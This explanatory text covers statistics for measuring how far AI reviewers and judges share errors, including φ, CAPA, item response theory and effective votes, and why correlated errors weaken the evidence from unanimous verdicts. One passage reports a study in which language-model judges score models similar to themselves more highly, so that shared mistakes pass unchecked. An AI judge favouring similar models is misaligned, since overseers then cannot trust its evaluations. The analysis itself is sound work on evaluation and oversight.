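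In the example, c_obs is 0.82 and c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result is 0.14/0.32, which is again 0.44. The two measures are equal whenever the reviewers have equal error rates.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret error consistency as a rate of copying. When two reviewers are equally accurate, an error consistency of 0.44 is what we would see if the second copied the first on 44% of items and answered independently on the rest. The comparison illustrates how much overlap 0.44 represents and doesn't imply that either reviewer copied the other.

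Both measures are harder to interpret when one reviewer is much better than the other. Suppose one is wrong on 5% of items and the other on 20%, and the weaker reviewer makes every error that the stronger one makes. The weaker reviewer then can't catch any of the stronger one's mistakes, yet φ is only 0.46 and error consistency only 0.35. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, deal with this by dividing φ by the largest value that the error rates allow:

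φ_max = (min(p₁, p₂) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

For this lopsided pair, the ratio is 1, which correctly shows that the overlap is as large as it can be. A report of a low φ should therefore include both error rates.

### Check whether they choose the same wrong answer

φ and error consistency treat any two wrong answers as a match. Suppose that on 66 of the 110 questions that both reviewers miss, they choose the same wrong option. With three equally attractive wrong options, they would match by chance a third of the time, on about 37 questions. The standard deviation of that count is about 5, so 66 is roughly six standard deviations too many.

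Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, made this calculation for every pair among 37 language models that had all taken MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. Even the least similar pair was 3 standard deviations above chance, and the median pair was 13 above. Chance can't explain the matches, but these figures are a poor measure of how large the overlap is, because the same excess rate of matches gives more standard deviations as the number of shared errors grows. Half of Bradley's pairs had more than 4,500 shared errors.

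Wrong options are also seldom equally attractive. Test writers often design an option to catch a specific mistake, such as forgetting to convert units. If one wrong option attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each, two independent reviewers who both err will match with probability 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15², or 53.5%. At that rate, we would expect about 59 matches in the 110 questions both got wrong, so the observed 66 is no longer remarkable.

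Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared error across 38 models and ten families of tests. Two models' wrong answers matched up to 3.2 times as often as they would if every wrong option were equally attractive. Tieman and Markou also calculated a fairer chance rate for each pair, based on how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models would match on each question.

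This correction can remove too much shared error if the aim is to show independence. If all 38 models learned the same misconception, the other 36 will also choose the wrong option that matches it, and the correction will count the pair's agreement as chance. A score of zero means that a pair is no more alike than other language models are, which is a weaker claim than independence. Where the data exist, wrong answers from people who took the same test would provide a baseline without this problem.

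Models can also share errors because they prefer certain answer letters. If two models tend to guess "C" when unsure, they will often make the same mistake without sharing any false belief about the subject. Ali (2026) compared 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors apart from overall skill, although it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali detected the preference by rotating the answer options and finding that it followed the letter, not the question. An organiser can also rotate the options and check which shared errors remain.

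*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used shuffling to account for models' preferences for certain answer letters. It kept fixed the number of times each model wrongly chose each option, shuffled those choices among the questions, and counted how often two models' choices matched. On 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 shared more wrong answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than shuffling was likely to produce. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 was inconclusive, with only 12 questions that both it and GPT-4.1 missed. Shuffling accounts for a model's general tendency to choose "C", but not for a wrong option that is tempting on a particular question.

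### Combine the two counts with CAPA

Chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, considers both where reviewers err and which answers they give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed it for multiple-choice questions. It has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

The difference is in how it defines the two terms. For each question, c_obs is the probability that the reviewers would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. To calculate this, we multiply the two reviewers' probabilities for each option, add the products, and then average over all questions. For chance agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two reviewers give to the correct option. Then

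c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

If a model's probabilities are unavailable, we can assign 1 to the option it chose and 0 to the others. In the example, the reviewers give the same answer to 710 + 66 = 776 questions, so c_obs is 0.776. With a₁ and a₂ both 0.8, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. CAPA is therefore 0.123/0.347, about 0.35. This value is lower than the error consistency of 0.44 because CAPA counts the 44 questions with different wrong answers as disagreements.

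Using probabilities avoids some misleading comparisons. If one reviewer puts 51% on "sound" and another puts 49%, their verdicts differ although their judgments are nearly identical. However, the last term of c_exp assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so CAPA also has the problem that Tieman and Markou measured.

| Measure | Value in the example | What it counts | What it leaves out |
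|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78% | Every matching answer | The agreement that accuracy alone would produce |
| φ | 0.44 | Errors on the same items, compared with what the error rates predict | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Error consistency | 0.44 | Items that both get right or both get wrong, compared with chance | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | Matching wrong answers | How often both are wrong |
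| CAPA | 0.35 | Matching answers, right or wrong, compared with chance | The attraction of particular wrong options |

It is sensible to report both φ and how often the reviewers agree when both are wrong, because a single combined number may not show which of the two is high. Tieman and Markou's measure can be separated into two parts. It is the share of cases with at least one reviewer error in which both reviewers give the same wrong answer, here 66 of 290, or 23%. This equals the share in which both err (110 of 290, or 38%) multiplied by the share of those in which their answers match (66 of 110, or 60%).

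When a verdict has two options, only one is wrong, so two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer and CAPA reduces to error consistency. To find out whether mistaken reviewers choose the same wrong answer, an organiser can ask a question with more possible answers, such as which of five steps in a proof contains the mistake.

### How much error language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, Stanford's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third by chance. On Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance, which is lower because most of the questions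 had ten options. Both chance rates assume equally attractive wrong options, so some of the excess agreement probably comes from wrong answers that are more tempting than others.

Averages can hide pairs of models that make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. Tempting wrong options are very unlikely to explain that much agreement. An organiser who found such a pair on a panel should count it as one reviewer, even if the companies disclosed no connection.

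The study then examined which features predict agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to agreement and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more on their errors too, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models did, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore select reviewers with unusually similar errors.

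Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. The next section covers whether hard questions explain such correlations.

Goel and colleagues also studied models that check other models' work. Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, scored against the key, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after adjusting for their accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and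 0.65. A likely reason is that a judge with the same mistaken belief marks the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar without also changing its ability.

Newer models share errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average φ was 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Pairs from different developers had the same averages, while pairs from the same developer averaged 0.53 and 0.40, so using different developers reduced the correlation only slightly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts on all three datasets. These results don't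 show whether correlation has risen since 2025, because the tests and the mix of models differ between studies.

Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation may bring little practical benefit. Rearranging the formula for φ gives the share of items that both reviewers get wrong:

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two reviewers are each wrong on 20% of items and φ is 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of items. Reducing φ to 0.26 lowers that share to 8.2%, while keeping φ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

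They tested this with 15 openly downloadable models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The errors of a panel's members can therefore become less correlated without a noticeable drop in the false claims they all accept.

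### How to choose the items

The questions with known answers should resemble the real task as closely as possible, because φ can differ greatly between tasks. In Chen's larger collection of models, it averaged 0.53 on mathematics, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions, although the sets of models also differed. A φ measured on school mathematics is weak evidence of whether two reviewers will overlook the same flaw in a clinical trial. The correlations that Zubeldia and colleagues found on astrophysics papers are more relevant to peer review than any of these exam results.

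The question format also affects how much shared error you measure. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the number of questions that every model missed rose from none to ten. Options give a model that doesn't know the answer a chance to guess it, and one lucky guess means that not every model missed the question. Real reviewers rarely choose from a list, so a multiple-choice test may make a panel look more independent than it is.

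For paper reviewing, suitable items include papers whose authors later published a correction and papers that experts have checked closely and found sound. The organiser should calculate φ separately for each group, as Li and Hai recommend, because a pooled figure mixes two different correlations. Suppose 500 papers are sound and 500 are flawed, and two harsh reviewers never miss a flaw but each wrongly reject 40% of the sound papers, independently of each other. Each is wrong on 200 papers, and both are wrong on 80. The pooled φ is 0.25, although their errors are independent within each group. The organiser mainly needs the correlation on flawed papers, where an error means missing the flaw, to judge what several "sound" verdicts are worth.

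### How many items to use

Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 items, with reviewers answering about 75% correctly and no more than 90%. Very accurate reviewers make too few errors to compare. Two reviewers who are each 98% accurate would each make only 20 errors on 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on fewer than one item on average.

Since chance affects any such count, the report should give a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues obtain one by bootstrapping:

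1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep both reviewers' answers to each item together.
2. Recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the running example, the interval for φ is about 0.37 to 0.51. With 100 items in the same proportions, it would be about 0.22 to 0.66. If several items come from one paper, the organiser should draw whole papers in step 1, because errors on the same paper may have a common cause.

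The upper end of the interval matters most for demonstrating independence. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 20 of 100 items and both are wrong on 6, compared with the 4 expected if their errors were independent. Then φ is 0.13, which is not significantly different from zero, but the interval reaches about 0.34, so a substantial correlation can't be ruled out. Small tests often miss real dependence, so a nonsignificant result is not evidence of independence.

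Testing many pairs creates the opposite risk. Ten reviewers form 45 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold about two pairs would look dependent even if none were. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, used a stricter threshold to avoid false accusations of cheating when screening large classes. The simplest way to set a stricter threshold is to divide 5% by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.1% for ten reviewers.

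### Check the answer key and the grading

Mistakes in the answer key can look exactly like shared errors. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on numerical estimates, and notes that this could come from similar training text, the way the questions were built, or faults in the key.

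In the running example, suppose that the key was wrong on 15 of the 66 questions with matching wrong answers, and that both reviewers' answer was right. Correcting the key reduces each reviewer's error count to 185 and their joint errors to 95. φ drops from 0.44 to 0.40, and agreement when both are wrong from 60% to 54%.

However, rechecking only the shared errors would bias the result. The key may also contain mistakes that both reviewers made, which would be scored as correct answers and hide real dependence. The organiser should therefore also have experts recheck a random sample of the items on which both reviewers matched the key.

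Automatic grading can introduce the same kind of fault. Chen's first grading program looked for the first letter in each reply and misread long replies, so its accuracy figure for Llama 4 Maverick was off by 26 percentage points. If such a program mistakenly marks two reviewers wrong on the same questions, it creates a correlation unrelated to their reasoning. Reading a few dozen replies beside their grades usually reveals the problem.

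## Separate shared difficulty from shared error

When φ is above zero, two reviewers fail on the same items more often than their error rates predict. This doesn't prove that they share a flaw, because some items are hard for everyone. To judge whether reviewers reasoned separately, an organiser has to estimate how many joint errors difficulty alone would produce. The estimate depends heavily on whether people or the models supply the measure of difficulty.

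### How hard items make separate reviewers fail together

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separating the teams completely does not make the programs' failures independent. They imagined all the programs that teams might write to one specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that would fail on it. If we draw two programs at random, both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

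probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

If two reviewers failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the square of the average failure rate. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty adds joint failures.

For example, suppose each reviewer fails with probability 0.001 on 90% of items and 0.1 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.0109, and squaring it gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.012% for two reviewers. The actual rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1%, which is about 8.4 times as high. Nearly all of these joint failures are on the hard items. Yet φ is only 0.08, so when errors are rare, φ can be small even if joint failures are much more common than predicted.

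Difficulty could also explain the example in the previous section, where two reviewers were each wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions and both wrong on 110, rather than the 40 expected from their error rates. Suppose each reviewer has a 65% chance of error on 250 hard questions and a 5% chance on the other 750. Each would still make about 200 errors, and both would be wrong on about 108 questions even if their errors were independent on every question. The φ of 0.44 could therefore arise without any shared flaw, if the questions vary this much in difficulty.

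The effect grows with the size of the panel. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical case in which an average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs failed about a hundred times less often than one program, but the formula for independent failures predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. On some inputs, a larger panel can do worse. If 60% of reviewers would miss a particular flaw, a majority vote of three misses it 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine misses it 73% of the time.

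All this assumes that the same items are hard for both reviewers. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered programs written by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two sets of difficulties, which can be negative. In the example with failure rates of 0.001 and 0.1, suppose the second reviewer's hard 10% doesn't overlap with the first's. Both would then fail on only 0.002% of items, less than a fifth of what independence predicts. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied similar reasoning to methods of finding faults, which is closer to what a panel of reviewers does. They concluded that a combination's value depends on a subtle interplay between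 how good each method is and how the methods depend on one another.

Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that perfectly isolated teams are also unlikely in practice, since developers often have a similar education and use the same reference books. AI reviewers learn from much of the same text, so they may fail together more often than they would from difficulty alone. The problem is to separate the effect of shared training text from the effect of difficulty.

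### Estimate difficulty with item response theory

Nobody can observe an item's difficulty directly. Item response theory, which comes from the study of psychological and educational tests, estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that reviewer j is right on item i is

P(right) = F(aᵢsⱼ + bᵢ).

Here sⱼ is the reviewer's ability and bᵢ is the item's easiness. The discrimination aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong reviewers from weak ones. F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, such as F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A computer searches for the abilities and item values that best fit the observed answers, assuming that reviewers answer independently once these values are fixed.

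If two reviewers have abilities 1 and 0, their chances of being right on an item with discrimination 1 and easiness 2 are 95% and 88%. On an item with the same discrimination and easiness −2, their chances are 27% and 12%.

A reviewer's residual on an item is the result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, minus the predicted probability of a right answer. The residual correlation is the correlation between two reviewers' residuals across all items. If both reviewers fail on the hard item, their residuals are −0.27 and −0.12, with a product of 0.03. If both fail on the easy item, the residuals are −0.95 and −0.88, with a product of 0.84. The joint failure on the easy item raises the correlation far more because the item's difficulty does little to explain it.

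These difficulty estimates depend on how a question is worded and on which models answer it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same tests in several languages. On average, the difficulty rankings of questions in two languages had a correlation of only 0.48 on a mathematics test and 0.47 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Part of the mismatch may come from imperfect translation or noisy estimates, but an organiser still can't look up a question's difficulty once and reuse it everywhere.

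### Estimated difficulty can hide what models share

A null model is an estimate of how much agreement independent reviewers would show. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice of null model affects findings of excess agreement, which they call monoculture. They used answers from the HELM and Hugging Face leaderboards, where earlier research had found strongly correlated errors. With null models that accounted only for accuracy, including the one used in CAPA, they also found strong correlations. When they used item response theory to account for difficulty, the correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

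Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for every answer option, so their adjustment also accounts for how attractive particular wrong options are. If every model has learned the same misconception, the method treats the matching wrong option as hard to reject, and the misconception is absent from the residuals. Their results therefore don't show that the models have little in common beyond finding the same questions hard.

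In another experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the null model fixed and changed which models they used to estimate difficulty. When they used only OpenAI's models on HELM, those models looked uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the estimated correlation among the same OpenAI models rose. They found the same pattern with programs they had trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests looked unrelated when analysed alone, and looked similar only after the researchers added other kinds of program, including 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

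Suppose ten reviewers are copies of one model and all get the same 200 of 1,000 items wrong. Estimating difficulty from these reviewers alone would make 200 items look practically impossible and 800 look trivial. Those estimates would predict each reviewer's errors almost perfectly, leaving no residual to correlate, so the ten copies would appear independent.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough null model can explain away any dependence between reviewers. For any pattern of joint errors, even one produced by copies of a single model, some hidden property of the items makes the reviewers independent once that property is fixed. With three reviewers, for example, one could label each item with the names of those who get it right. This gives eight possible labels, and in general 2^m labels are enough for m reviewers. Once we know an item's label, we learn nothing more about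 one reviewer's result from another's, because the label already includes both.

Such a label only restates the results, so it isn't a sensible measure of difficulty, but a null model can gradually approach it. When Jo and colleagues gave each model several abilities instead of one, the residual correlations on both leaderboards moved toward zero as the number of abilities increased. The claim that reviewers are independent after allowing for difficulty therefore means little without the null model and the set of reviewers used to fit it.

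Their title calls monoculture subjective, but they don't treat all null models as equally good. Their guidelines ask evaluators to do three things:

- Choose varied models and questions, and choose null models from theory, not from how well they fit the data. This includes deciding which causes of agreement to treat as expected and which to treat as the thing being measured.
- Compare the results under every reasonable null model.
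- If the results differ, look for the reason.

They followed this advice by giving each model two ability scores and plotting them. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which seemed to match developers and model families but did not match overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. An adjustment that removed these clusters would remove the effect of common origins, so Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is real on that leaderboard. On HELM, the models differed almost entirely in overall ability. That could mean they are independent, or that they are all too alike for what they share to show up in the data.

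The same uncertainty affects *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a Future Shock working paper covering 395 models and 27,842 items. The median CAPA between models was 0.498, and after an item-response adjustment the median residual correlation was −0.018. Zinner takes this as a sign that most joint failures came from shared difficulty. However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, only about 4% of possible model pairs had enough items in common to compare, and the public data are too summarised for outsiders to repeat the whole analysis. In a newer test, ten models answered the same 1,500 fresh items, and a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

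Goel and colleagues tested whether hard questions explained their finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They grouped questions by the share of models that answered correctly and found nearly the same average CAPA in each group, though it was slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation for the trend, but it doesn't show how much of the overall similarity comes from difficulty.

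They also found a steeper trend among models that had received further training to follow instructions. The CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.04 before this training to 0.17 after it. Similar training data may be the cause, or the earlier versions may have guessed more, which would have scattered their errors.

### Measure difficulty by human disagreement

Difficulty seems to explain much less when it is measured from people's answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli gave nine models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. Kohli sorted 1,000 pairs into three groups by how much the people disagreed, then simulated a panel whose members had the real models' error patterns within each group but erred independently. The simulated majority was right about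 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real one. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten groups.

Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among the items within each group, which kept every model's error rate in the group but broke any other connection between the models. The average φ was 0.06 in the shuffled data and 0.39 in the real data, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39.

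Both difficulty and shared bias seem to have contributed to the 51 items that all nine models got wrong. Thirty-six of them were in the group with the most human disagreement, and only five were in the group with the least. But on about half of the 51, the models wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items. That looks more like a shared bias toward one label than an effect of difficulty.

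Kohli's results can differ so much from those of Jo and colleagues because their methods would classify some items in opposite ways. For example, people may easily recognise a claim as false while every model accepts it because the same error is common in the models' training text. If difficulty is measured by human disagreement, this item is easy and the models' shared failure counts as excess error, but if it is measured by the models' own answers, the item is hard and the failure is expected.

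Human disagreement can also miss real difficulty. If converting a paper to plain text scrambles a table, every model may misread it, while people who see the original page have no trouble. Sorting items into only three groups also leaves variation in difficulty within each group, and by Eckhardt and Lee's formula this variation creates joint errors that Kohli's method attributes to the models. The explained share doubled with ten groups, which suggests that 6.8% is too low. Difficulty estimated from the models has the opposite bias, because it can include their shared misconceptions. The true share probably lies between the two studies' figures, but the studies used different tests and models, so those figures aren't exact limits.

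The 1,000-question example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose people rate 250 questions as hard, and each reviewer is wrong on 120 of those and 80 of the rest. If errors were independent within each group, we would expect 120²/250 + 80²/750, or about 66, joint errors. Suppose instead that difficulty estimated from other models' answers divides the questions into the groups with 65% and 5% error rates.

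| Null model | Joint errors expected | Observed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 40 | 110 | 70 |
| Accuracy within groups that people rated | 66 | 110 | 44 |
| Accuracy within groups estimated from other models | 108 | 110 | 2 |

An organiser could publish only the bottom row and claim that the reviewers have almost nothing in common, or a critic could publish only the top row and claim that almost two-thirds of their joint errors reveal a shared flaw.

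### When thirty separate estimates share one mistake

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* avoids some of these difficulties by using numerical answers. It tested 15 openly downloadable models on Fermi problems, which call for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. Teams of up to 30 copies of the same model gave about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions before any discussion.

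The study measured each answer's error in powers of ten and split it into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average. If the true answer is 1,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 100,000, the estimates share an error of two powers of ten and differ only in their deviations from 100,000.

Once the question and the batch of runs were fixed, the deviations of two team members were practically uncorrelated (between −0.01 and 0.03), so the answers were independent by this test. But these deviations were a small part of the error. Across questions, the total errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Averaging the answers of a team of thirty reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been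 74% to 79%.

Three rounds of debate among the agents reduced the spread within five-member teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Combining five models of similar accuracy helped somewhat more. The mixed team had 6.6% less error than the models' separate teams, though it did not beat the best of the five.

The study could explain only part of the shared error. Every model overestimated quantities below around two million and underestimated larger ones, and this tendency typically accounted for 17% of the shared error. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions made little difference. The models were fairly small, with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger reviewers might do better. Still, independence given the item is a weak standard, because separate runs of one model can meet it while all repeating the same mistake.

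### Separate reasoning and separate evidence

Whether reviewers reasoned separately is a different question from whether a user may count their verdicts as separate evidence. If two reviewers both miss a flaw because it is hard to see, their joint failure isn't evidence that one copied the other or that they learned the same mistake. But it misleads anyone relying on their verdicts just as badly as a copied or learned mistake would.

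The three "sound" verdicts on the astrophysics paper illustrate this. With reviewers who were each 80% accurate and fully independent, they put the odds that the paper was sound at 64 to 1. Now suppose that the reviewers share nothing except the paper, but that flaws vary in difficulty:

| Kind of flaw | Share of flawed papers | One reviewer misses it | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 75% | 5% | 0.01% |
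| Hard to find | 25% | 65% | 27.5% |
| All flaws | 100% | 20% | 6.9% |

Each reviewer still misses 20% of flaws, but 6.9% of flaws now get past all three, instead of 0.8%. If all three still call a sound paper "sound" 51.2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.512/0.069. The odds that the paper is sound fall to about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88% instead of 98.5%.

The organiser could truthfully say that these reviewers worked separately and that difficulty explains every joint miss. This would not restore the odds of 64 to 1, because the user doesn't know whether the paper contains a flaw that is hard to find. If the user learned that any flaw in it would be hard to find, the three verdicts would be even weaker evidence, at 1.9 to 1. Joint misses caused by difficulty are therefore consistent with separate reasoning, but they always reduce how much the reviewers' agreement is worth.

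The cause still matters for deciding how to improve a panel. If reviewers miss the same flaws because they learned the same misconception, a reviewer with different training may catch them. If the flaws are hard for everyone to find, the panel more likely needs a more capable reviewer, better tools or access to the underlying data.

### Choose the null models before seeing the results

An organiser can make almost any panel look independent by trying several null models and publishing the most favourable one. The following procedure makes that harder.

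1. State which question the test will answer. To find out how much agreement is worth, measure how often the reviewers fail together on a realistic mix of items, without subtracting anything for difficulty. The remaining steps are for testing whether the reviewers reasoned separately.
2. Name the null models and publish the list before collecting verdicts. It should include at least accuracy alone, accuracy within groups of items that people have rated for difficulty, and an item-response model with a single ability. For each, state which causes of agreement it treats as expected.
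3. Get the human ratings from people who haven't seen the models' answers. For flawed papers, a good measure is the share of experts who missed the flaw when they read the paper alone.
4. Estimate the models' difficulty from a wide range of models, leaving out the pair under test. Include different developers, sizes and training methods, and add human answers if possible. Leaving out the pair is not enough by itself, because the other models may have learned the same mistake.
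5. Report the observed joint errors beside the number expected under every null model on the list, with confidence intervals.
6. If the null models disagree, read the items responsible, starting with those that people found easy and the reviewers missed together. Look for a wrong answer key, a damaged table or a false belief that the reviewers have in common.

A residual correlation near zero is weak evidence of independence if it appears only when the organiser estimates difficulty from similar models, because ten copies of one model would produce the same result.

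## Work out how many independent opinions a panel is worth

The error correlation φ compares two reviewers at a time. For a larger panel, an organiser can average φ over all pairs and convert the result into the effective number of votes, which is the number of uncorrelated reviewers whose average would be as steady as the panel's. This number shows how little each extra reviewer adds when errors overlap, but the chance that a unanimous verdict is right needs a separate calculation.

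### Derive the effective number of votes

Score each reviewer 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. If a reviewer is wrong with probability p, the variance of its score is v = p(1 − p), or 0.16 for an error rate of 20%. Now average the scores of n reviewers with the same error rate. The variance of that average combines n individual variances with the covariances of n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which are φv on average:

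variance of the average = (nv + n(n − 1)φv) / n² = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)φ).

The average of m uncorrelated reviewers has variance v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews in ten streets amount to fewer independent opinions than a thousand across a country. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli applied the formula to nine models whose φ averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs. Their effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

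As the panel grows, the number of independent votes it is worth approaches a ceiling of 1/φ, which is 2.56 here. At the same φ of 0.391, three reviewers are worth 1.68 votes, five are worth 1.95 and a hundred are worth 2.52. Halving φ to about 0.2 would make the nine reviewers worth 3.5 votes, more than a panel of any size could reach at 0.391.

The formula works best when all pairs of reviewers are about equally correlated. Suppose a panel has eight copies of one model and one independent reviewer. The average φ is 28/36, or 0.78, so the formula gives 1.25 votes, even though the panel contains two independent opinions. Dropping seven of the copies would raise the result to 2. The correlations between Kohli's pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, but a second method that allows for unequal correlations gave almost the same answer, 2.16.

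The effective number of votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority is. Sasahara and colleagues give an example with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and all three are wrong on 20%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.52, so they are worth about 1.5 independent votes. Yet their majority is right 80% of the time, slightly more often than the 78.4% expected from three equally accurate, independent advisers.

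### Why more unanimity can mean less

How much evidence a unanimous verdict provides depends on how the reviewers came to agree. Suppose each reviewer is 80% accurate. On 30% of items, a shared influence, such as a misleading passage or a common misconception, leads them all to the same verdict, which is also right 80% of the time. On the other 70%, they judge independently.

The probability that three reviewers are all right is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8³, or 59.8%, and the probability that they are all wrong is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or 6.6%. Starting from even odds, three "sound" verdicts on the astrophysics paper raise the odds that it is sound to 9.1 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 if the reviewers were independent. With nine reviewers, the probabilities are 33.4% and 6.0%, and nine "sound" verdicts raise the odds to only 5.6 to 1.

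| Unanimous reviewers | Odds if independent | Odds with 30% sharing | Effective votes with 30% sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 9.1 to 1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 262,144 to 1 | 5.6 to 1 | 2.6 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions after the third reviewer. An organiser therefore can't calculate the odds by treating 2.6 effective votes as 2.6 independent reviewers, which would give about 39 to 1.

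Six more "sound" verdicts make the paper less likely to be sound, because all six are more likely to agree with the first three reviewers when those three are wrong. If the first three are all wrong, they are probably repeating a common verdict, and the next six will all agree with them 91% of the time. If the first three are right, they are more likely to have judged independently, so at least one of the next six may well make a mistake, and all six agree only 56% of the time. As the panel grows, the odds fall back toward the 4 to 1 of a single reviewer. Sasahara and colleagues point to earlier work on this "paradox of unanimity".

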